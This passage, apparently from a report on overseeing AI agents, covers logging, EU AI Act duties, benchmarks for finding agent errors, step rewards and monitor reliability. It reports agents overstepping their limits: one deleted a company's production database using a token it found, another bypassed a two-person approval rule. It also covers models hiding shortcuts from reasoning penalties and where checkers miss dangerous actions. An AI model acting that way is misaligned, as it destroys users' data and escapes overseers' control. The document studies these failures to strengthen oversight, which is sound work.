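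The log records errors that left no signal, but doesn't mark them as errors. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by coding agents. In 40, an explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent's first edit to the code. In the other seven, the agent failed silently, usually by submitting a fix that did not solve the problem. A filter for error messages would miss these runs. The log can still help once someone notices the failure. If the team leader finds a 2023 invoice in the 2026 subfolder, the log can show which other files the agent dated in the same way.

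A supervisor learns nothing from a log they never open, and people who have stopped checking an agent's results are unlikely to start reading its records. The harness could send the team leader one line a week, such as "195 repairs this month, up from 45 in January; one lock removed". This would take a few seconds to read and give the team leader a reason to open a particular record, though they may learn to ignore it too.

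### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets logging and oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but one that sorts a shared folder probably would not. The main duties are in Article 12 on record-keeping, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

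| Article | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
| 14 | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely |
| 26 | Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months; employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using it at work |

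None of these articles mentions corrected errors. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and a provider might argue that a successful retry is irrelevant to risk. Article 14 still gives a reason to record retries, because anomalies are hard to detect in a system whose log omits its corrections.

Yue Zhao objects that Article 12 requires records but doesn't specify which ones are needed to check a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. Technical standards may supply some of this detail. By September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

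These duties do not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It left the wording of the three articles unchanged. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

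## Reviewing runs step by step, by people and by models

A log becomes useful when someone judges the steps it records, either while the agent works or after it has finished. In the shared folder example, a reviewer who sees step 22 before the agent carries it out can stop it from removing the lock. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning can restore the lock and call accounts, but the auditors may already have lost an hour looking for the spreadsheet.

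Both kinds of review take a lot of time. Suppose agents complete 1,000 runs a week, each with 100 steps, and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each step. Reading everything would take about 278 hours a week, which is full-time work for seven people. Ten seconds may be enough to check that an invoice went into the right subfolder, but not to judge a page of code.

Reviewing during the run also holds up the agent. At ten seconds a step, the reviewer adds almost 17 minutes to each run.

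### How well people find errors in a run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could read the agent's steps and summaries, look through screenshots and watch the browser live. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants realised this, one because the agent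 raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished run. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's main actions | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
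| Checklist of the task's requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this impression because it shows a sensible plan but leaves out the details of how the agent carried it out. But the tasks also differed between summaries, which may explain some of the differences.

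For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per run | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
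| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface made people faster at catching errors, but they made only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

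The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so doubt was a good reason to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green check marks contributed. The interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record indicated that it was, even if the record was wrong.

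Twelve people are too few to measure these effects precisely. The study also made review easier in some ways than it would be at work. Participants knew their job was to judge the answer, errors were common, and they could use the browser to redo the task. A supervisor whose agent rarely fails would probably look less closely.

At the study's pace of 233 seconds a run, reviewing 1,000 runs would take about 65 hours instead of the estimated 278. But participants worked this fast partly by checking what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

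### Models that look for the first mistake

An AI model can read a run much faster than a person. To test how well models find errors, Rahman and colleagues used TRAVERSE, their benchmark of 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. A model reads a run and gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. The table shows how often six leading models named exactly the right step in failed runs.

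| Model | Software runs | Command-line runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% |

None of them found the first mistake in even a third of these runs. They did better on the much shorter biology runs, where the best model found it in 63%. Newer models may do better, but a perfect score isn't realistic because human annotators sometimes disagreed about where the first mistake was. The models often came close. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in 49% of software runs, which would save a human reviewer a lot of reading.

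A reviewer first needs to know which runs to open, and the models were unreliable at this as well. About half of the software runs in TRAVERSE had failed. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs but also, judging from its published precision, about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed runs and about 17% of the correct ones.

Suppose a company used these models to screen its 1,000 weekly runs, 18% of which fail, and the models performed as they did on TRAVERSE's software runs.

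| Screening | Runs a person reads | Time at ten seconds a step | Failed runs nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 278 hours | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 597 | 166 hours | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 197 | 55 hours | 123 |

GPT-5.5 saves less than half of the work, while Claude Opus 4.6 saves most of it but misses two thirds of the failures.

In tests by Rahman and colleagues, the best models detected failed runs only slightly better than a model that flagged every run would have. The tests used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The best score was 88% on command-line runs and 70% on software runs. Flagging every run would have scored about 86% on command-line runs, because three quarters of them had failed, and about 68% on software runs. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models detect failure far more reliably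 in command-line runs, but flagging every run would have produced a gap of about the same size.

### Scout, a small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model for this job that is very small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters. They gave a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, human-checked labels that marked each step of a run as correct or wrong. Gemini wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate these analyses, using 1,904 runs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Scout produced several analyses of each run and received a higher reward for more accurate labels.

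Designing the reward was difficult because about 91% of the steps were correct. Let *R*c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and *R*i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. The table shows the problem with the obvious reward, the average of *R*c and *R*i, for a run in which 10 of 100 steps are wrong.

| Scout's labels | *R*c | *R*i | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
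| Calls every step correct | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Finds 3 wrong steps, with 18 false alarms | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Finds 8 wrong steps, with 9 false alarms | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

With the average, Scout would earn half of the maximum without looking for errors, and a weak attempt to find them would earn hardly any more. With the product, it earns nothing unless it both finds wrong steps and leaves some correct ones alone. For a failed run, the full reward is

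0.7 × *R*c × *R*i + 0.3 × *V*

where *V* is 1 if Scout is right about whether the whole run contains an error, and 0 otherwise. The second term is there because the product stays at zero until Scout finds its first wrong step, which would give it nothing to learn from early in training. For a run without errors, Scout earns the first 0.7 only if it labels every step correct.

According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout was better than much larger models at finding the first mistake in runs outside its training data, including biology runs, although it had trained only on software and command-line work. They also used Scout to choose between several attempts at the same task, keeping the one it rated most likely to be correct.

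| Benchmark | Success of a single attempt | Success when Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

On Terminal-Bench, where the gain was largest, success rose to only 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the choosing. That benchmark has 89 tasks, so Scout's gain comes from seven or eight of them. A small model can evidently learn from good examples how to find mistakes.

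Choosing the best attempt makes the agent more reliable, but it doesn't by itself inform a supervisor. On Terminal-Bench it almost halves the number of failures that a person would see, and it discards the rejected attempts along with their errors. Someone could set up a harness to keep those attempts and show the supervisor Scout's estimate of where each one went wrong. The method also requires a safe copy of the environment for each attempt, which is possible when an agent writes a program but not when it sends real emails.

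### Predicting which errors will correct themselves

Reviewers could also save time by ignoring errors that the agent is about to fix. Duan and colleagues found that agents corrected about half of their errors, and built ReCoF to predict which errors an agent will correct. When an error occurs, ReCoF receives the task and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. Classifiers trained on earlier errors detect patterns that preceded a recovery. Separately, a language model estimates how hard this error will be for this agent to correct. ReCoF combines the two, weighting the classifiers according to the language model's estimate and which model runs the agent. If it predicts no recovery, a person or another system can step in.

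Duan and colleagues tested it on 238 errors from desktop tasks.

| Agent's model | Unresolved errors that ReCoF identified | Unresolved errors that it missed | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7% | 25.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 35.6% | 72.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.9% | 41.1% | 71.1% |

ReCoF did better than the language model alone, which identified between 44% and 57% of unresolved errors. Still, ReCoF missed between a quarter and two fifths of these errors, which most needed attention, and about three in ten of its warnings were about errors that the agent later corrected.

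ReCoF would probably perform worse in real use. It was given the time of each error by annotators who had seen the whole run, whereas a working system would have to detect the error first. If a detector caught 70% of unresolved errors and ReCoF then recognised 64% of those, only about 45% would reach a person. Duan and colleagues also didn't intervene in any runs, so they measured how well ReCoF predicts recovery but not whether acting on its predictions helps.

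The larger problem for supervision is that the rule leaves out errors the agent corrects. ReCoF is meant to help agents complete tasks, and an error stops mattering for that purpose once the agent gets past it. If the file server refuses to move the budget spreadsheet and the agent is about to remove the lock, a perfect version of ReCoF would correctly predict that the agent will recover, and would advise waiting. A supervisor who relied on ReCoF would therefore miss corrected errors more consistently as its predictions improved.

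A supervisor therefore needs a second rule for choosing what to review, one that doesn't depend on whether the agent will recover. It could select every repair that changed something outside the agent and a random sample of the others. The supervisor could still use ReCoF to decide which stuck agents to help first.

### Rewarding steps in training

Developers face the same choice when they train a model. They can base the training signal on the final result alone (outcome supervision) or on the individual steps (process supervision).

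*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using primary-school maths problems. Training on final answers gave an error rate of 16.6%, close to the 14.8% from training on human-written solutions. People also checked the reasoning behind right answers. In the best model trained directly on final answers, 12.4% of these solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best method that used feedback on steps. The raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Reviewing only the outcomes of agents' work likewise misses wrong steps behind right results.

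Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on harder problems and at a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People supplied 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores another model's work, and had it choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On recent science and maths exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

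To save labour, people mostly labelled solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues simulated this strategy and found that it made labels about 2.6 times as useful. Their results show that step labels produce better judges, but they did not go on to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether step labels also produce better-behaved agents.

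Their method also gives no credit for self-correction. The labels they used stop at the first wrong step, and a solution's score is the estimated probability that every step is correct, so a solution should score badly even if the model later fixes its error. That would favour an agent that makes few errors over one that makes many and corrects them, which a supervisor might welcome. But if a model loses reward for every visible mistake, it may learn to make its mistakes less visible. In the small training run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, the model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts once a penalty reached its written reasoning.

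#### Step rewards for agents

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards alone, and that feedback on steps can lead to needlessly long reasoning. Outcome rewards take little effort to produce, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that a run that contains errors can still earn them if it happens to end well.

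Human step labels are too expensive to collect on a large scale, so researchers look for substitutes. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to check each step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer was right, rewarding it only for the prediction. Because careful checking improves the prediction, the model learned to check steps without anyone labelling them. A 4-billion-parameter model performed strongly after training on 3,200 solutions.

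A correct step is harder to define for an agent than for a maths problem. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an agent's actions are not clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate their correctness from eventual outcomes. This brings back the weakness of outcome supervision. If removing a lock usually leads to a tidy folder, a reward model trained this way will score the removal as a good step. Agents can also exploit a reward model's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against such scores can raise them without reasoning any better.

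Step rewards can make results worse. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that they avoid this only if every way of acting that earns the highest total step reward also gives the best final outcome. For example, if a developer gives the folder-sorting agent one point for each successful move, the agent can earn unlimited points by moving the same invoice back and forth.

A technique called potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding changes in a measure of progress. If the measure is the number of files in the right place, the agent gains a point when it files the invoice and loses it when it moves the invoice out again. The total of these points depends only on how the folder looked at the start and the end, so they don't change which strategy is best. If the best strategy included removing the lock, it still does. To teach the agent to leave locks alone, the developer has to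 count a missing lock as a bad outcome or penalise its removal directly.

### Supervising the monitors

If an AI monitor reads the steps, someone has to check whether the monitor is reliable. Another model could do this, but that model would need checking too. This would matter less if the models made different mistakes, because a second monitor would catch much of what the first one missed.

An agent reviewing its own actions is the least independent monitor. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions, presented either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done. Models tended to rate actions as safer and more correct when they appeared to be their own. In one test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak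 appeared to be its own action.

The bias was strongest for bad work, which makes it harder for the model to tell good work from bad. When models rated code in a fresh conversation, they rated a patch that worked above one that didn't about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated their own code in the same response in which they wrote it. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

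A developer can reduce the bias by running the monitor in a fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when models judged actions that people or other models had produced. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of actions produced by others, so a monitor can seem more reliable in testing than it is when checking its own work.

#### Monitors with the same blind spots

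A monitor built on a different model avoids this bias, but it may still make the same mistakes as the agent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false statement. If the first accepts a share *p*₁ of false statements and the second a share *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both accept a share

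*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two monitors each accept 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, 1% of false statements get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% do. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family, using one way of reading the models' internal states. The average for models from different families was 0.26, which would lower the share that gets past both monitors to 3.3%. Keeping both monitors in the same family but replacing one with a model that accepts only 5% of false statements would lower the share more, to 2.9%.

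The measurements also suggest that accuracy matters more than variety. With that method, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues tested open models on fixed statements, and they note that errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges another's work. They also cite a study in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two. A company that adds a second or third monitor should therefore not assume that each one removes most of the remaining errors.

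Reviewers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, which for an agent might be "the agent had permission to remove the lock" and "the agent did not have permission to remove the lock". If two monitors each label both statements true, they must share an error. In tests of models' written answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't expose the rest, in which both models label the false statement true and the true one false.

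#### Where the regress can stop

A simple program can do some checks without another model's judgement. For example, if the file server reports every lock that disappears, a program can alert the team leader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* makes a similar distinction between a learned judge, which predicts whether a step is right, and a programmed check, which tests a fixed condition. Programmed checks don't share a model's blind spots, but they catch only the problems someone defined in advance.

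People have to read some of the runs, including ones the monitor did not flag. A supervisor who opens only flagged runs will find the monitor's false alarms but never the errors it missed. Reading 300 unflagged runs of 100 steps each would take about 83 hours at ten seconds a step.

Planting errors takes less work than other ways of estimating how much a monitor misses, as it does with human reviewers. A monitor doesn't get tired, so a company can test it on thousands of planted errors. But the test's value depends on which errors people plant. If most are wrong file names and failed commands, a monitor could score well and still miss an agent that removes a colleague's lock.

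## Limiting what an agent may do to recover on its own

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

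The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the software used only for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. This deleted the live database, which was stored on the volume, along with its backups.

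The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS found out about this attempt at self-correction because it failed so badly. If the volume had held only test data, the same decisions might have passed for a successful repair, and nobody would then have had a reason to ask where the agent got its token.

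### Which limit would have stopped each decision

| What the agent did | A limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Tried to fix the credential mismatch by itself | A duty to stop and report when access fails |
| Searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file | A sandbox that holds only the files the task needs, or a check that blocks searches for credentials |
| Used a token created for managing domains | A token that works only for domains |
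| Assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment | A token that works only in the test environment |
| Sent the command to delete the volume | Confirmation by a person who can see what the volume is for |

A cap on retries would not have helped, because a single command did the damage. Written rules didn't help either. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted an instruction never to run destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. The rule's wording didn't cover a command to Railway, although its purpose clearly did.

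The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of what they did, so the apology is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Railway's account supports the main facts, including the token and the command.

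The two companies disagree about who was responsible. Crane accused Cursor of advertising safeguards that failed, and was harsher about Railway, writing that all its tokens had full powers and that it kept backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab answered for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that narrower tokens existed but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. Railway also kept emergency backups elsewhere, and it restored the data.

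Others blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." This is true, but an agent that can read a file can use any token in it, so the distinction offers little protection.

The simplest missing limit was a way to undo the deletion. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, eleven days before the agent deleted PocketOS's database. A Railway employee explained the difference to that customer in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. Railway has since added the 48-hour period to deletions requested by programs.

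### What each kind of limit preserves and costs

Under bounded autonomy, an agent may act and correct itself only within limits that someone set in advance. These limits differ in what a supervisor can still see or do, and in how many tasks go unfinished.

| Limit | What it preserves for the supervisor | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped permissions | A refusal in the log when the agent tries something outside its job | Tasks that turn out to need the missing permission |
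| Sandbox | Assurance that a bad repair stays inside it | Tasks that need outside systems, and work to set it up |
| Undo and snapshots | Time to reverse an action after learning of it | Very few tasks, but some storage |
| Cap on retries | An interruption when the agent is stuck | Tasks that a later attempt would have completed |
| Checkpoint before a state-changing action | A chance to refuse before anything changes | The supervisor's attention, and tasks that stall when nobody answers |
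| Duty to stop and report | A visible failure with a reason attached | Tasks that the agent could have rescued harmlessly |

In the shared folder, scoped permissions would mean giving the agent an account that can move files but can't change access settings. The agent could still sort the folder, but it couldn't unlock the budget spreadsheet, so the spreadsheet would stay out of place and the team leader could ask about it. It is hard to predict what access a task will need, and people often grant more than that because it is easier, as PocketOS did with its token. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon agent that was supposed to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

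A sandbox limits the damage even from mistakes nobody predicted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Undo reduces the number of completed tasks the least because the agent never has to wait. It can also inform people. For example, Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the volume when a deletion enters the queue. But undo doesn't work for a payment or an email to a customer, and it helps only if somebody notices the error in time. A team leader might not notice for months that an invoice was deleted.

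Undo can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw a volume still listed after deleting it, concluded that the command had failed, and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

A cap on retries prevents some wasted or risky attempts but leaves more tasks unfinished. If each attempt at a repair works half the time, a cap of three leaves one error in eight unresolved. A cap of ten leaves only about one in a thousand, but it gives a stuck agent ten chances to find a harmful workaround. A low cap is probably enough for most errors, since half of the successful corrections on desktop tasks in Duan and colleagues' data took no more than two steps.

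Cyber Sierra, a company in Singapore, allows three rounds of revision for an agent that fills in security questionnaires. Automatic checks score each draft, and the run ends if the draft still falls short after the third round. The example comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

### Checkpoints before state-changing actions

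Most of an agent's steps only read or search for something. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether failures come mainly from the steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. These made up only 14% to 18% of the steps in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer.

For each run, they compared the numbers of state-changing actions and other actions with those in a successful run of the same task. They then estimated how much each mismatch reduced the odds of success. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, one mismatch in state-changing actions multiplied the odds by 0.04, while one mismatch in other actions multiplied them by 0.81. If a run had an 80% chance of success, one mismatch in state-changing actions would lower it to about 14%, and one in other actions would lower it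 to about 76%.

Part of this gap comes from how the benchmark scores runs. It compares the final booking records with the expected ones, so an unnecessary refund ruins the result almost by definition, while an unnecessary search doesn't change them. The finding is still useful, because a supervisor also cares more about wrong refunds than about wasted searches.

Cuadron and colleagues then built a safeguard that describes each proposed state-changing action in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before the action and removes outdated parts of the conversation from the agent's memory. The table shows success rates on a version of the benchmark in which the researchers had corrected faulty tasks.

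| Model | Airline tasks, without and with the safeguard | Shop tasks, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% to 78.2% | 66.9% to 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% to 82.0% | 81.4% to 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% to 80.3% | 82.3% to 81.0% |

Success rose in five of the six comparisons. In a separate test of Qwen3-Thinking, confirmation without the reminders raised success from 58.0% to 68.7% on the airline tasks and from 66.9% to 80.5% on the shop tasks. Checkpoints can therefore help agents complete more tasks, because the person who answers may catch an error the agent would have missed.

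These results probably overstate how well checkpoints work. Another AI model played the customer and replied at once, however many questions it got. It also had the information the agent needed, which was what the customer wanted. The team leader in the shared folder example, by contrast, doesn't know about the auditors and might approve removing the lock.

The content of a confirmation request also matters. If the agent at PocketOS had asked to delete a test volume, which is apparently what it took the volume to be, Crane might well have agreed. Crane wanted Railway to display the name of the service using the volume, which would have been better than the agent's description because it would have come from Railway's own data on what the volume was for.

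### How many stops a supervisor would face

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day, each with 100 steps and an average of two errors. A supervisor takes one minute to deal with each stop.

| When agents stop | Stops a day | Supervisor's time |
|---|---|---|
| Before every state-changing action, if these are 16% of steps | 16,000 | 267 hours |
| At every error | 2,000 | 33 hours |
| Only when a repair needs an irreversible action, if 5% do | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

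Confirming every action that changes state works for a short conversation about a flight, but here it would take far more time than stopping at every error. Stopping only for irreversible repairs gives one person a manageable amount of work, with time for more careful checks. At five minutes each, the stops would take just over eight hours in total.

The stops reduce the number of completed tasks only if nobody responds to them. Under the success formula, agents that make an error in 2% of their steps and correct 90% of those errors complete 82% of their runs. If every irreversible repair ended the run instead, the success rate would fall to about 75%, assuming these repairs would have worked as often as the others. Ending the run at every error would reduce it to 13%.

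An agent has to stop less often when more of its actions can be undone. If the harness keeps a snapshot of every file for a month, the agent can delete a file without stopping, because the file can be restored. If snapshots made half of the irreversible repairs reversible, the supervisor would have 50 stops a day instead of 100 and could still reverse the other 50 repairs.

The rule leaves 1,900 repairs a day that no one sees unless the harness logs them. It would also miss dangerous actions that the agent doesn't regard as repairs, such as a file deletion it considers part of the job. A checkpoint should therefore depend on the action, whatever the agent's reason for it. Such a checkpoint would have covered the agent that destroyed weeks of somebody's computation while clearing a full disk.

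### Claude Code's automatic check

When an agent can write and run any command, it is hard to tell in advance which actions are irreversible. Claude Code's auto mode leaves this decision to another AI model. Anthropic built the mode because of approval fatigue. Users had approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, so most of the interruptions changed nothing. The users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

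Reading, searching and changing files inside the project skip the check because they can do little damage. The user can review and reverse the file changes through version control. Most other actions, including commands and requests to outside services, go to the checking model. A quick filter first either allows the action or flags it, with a bias towards blocking. If the action is flagged, the model examines it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

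The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or what its tools returned. This prevents the agent from using its explanations to win approval, and makes it harder for hidden instructions on a web page to influence the decision. But the checking model also lacks some relevant facts. If an agent cancels a computing job by its number, for example, the checking model can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

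Anthropic's auto mode has more than twenty default rules, and some of them prohibit risky kinds of self-correction. In one example from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Auto mode blocks this, but PocketOS was using an Anthropic model in Cursor's harness, which didn't have this check. Auto mode also blocks an agent from retrying a failed release with an option that skips the safety test. Other rules forbid switching off logs, changing the agent's own permissions, and altering shared resources that the agent didn't create. The rule on shared resources would probably cover a colleague's lock.

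Anthropic measured how often the check blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

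With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the check may be worse at catching. Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement on running without any checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. It doesn't report how often tired users would have caught the same 52 actions, the comparison that matters most for people with approval fatigue.

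If the check performed equally well in the company with 1,000 runs a day, it would block about 83 of the 100 irreversible repairs and miss 17. It would also wrongly block around 400 of the other 99,900 actions. That is an error rate of only 0.4%, but false alarms would still outnumber correct blocks by almost five to one.

Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive by returning each block to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The user hears about blocks only after repeated ones. This saves tasks that would otherwise stall, but it also makes each block another error that the agent corrects by itself. A supervisor has to look for the blocks in the log to learn how often an agent tries something dangerous.

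### Where the limits belong

Several scales rank agents by how much they leave to people. IMDA describes four levels and refers to a scale published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. At the lowest level, a person approves every action. At the next, the agent and the person work together, and the agent asks before significant steps. Above that, it asks only at critical points, such as deleting a database. At the highest, the person observes and may review the actions afterwards.

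A single scale leaves out what the agent can do. IMDA therefore treats an agent's range of possible actions separately from its autonomy. An agent that freely searches a company's files but can't change them has a lot of autonomy and little power to do damage. The agent at PocketOS became more dangerous when it found the token, although nobody had raised its level of autonomy.

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that no one should build agents at the top of the autonomy scale. They define a fully autonomous system as one that can write and run its own code without constraints set by people. They argue that risks to people increase as users give up more control, and that safety risks are the most serious. Their position permits agents that work within firm limits, so in practice it matters which limits count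 as firm. An agent that can run any command and is restrained only by written instructions is close to what they oppose.

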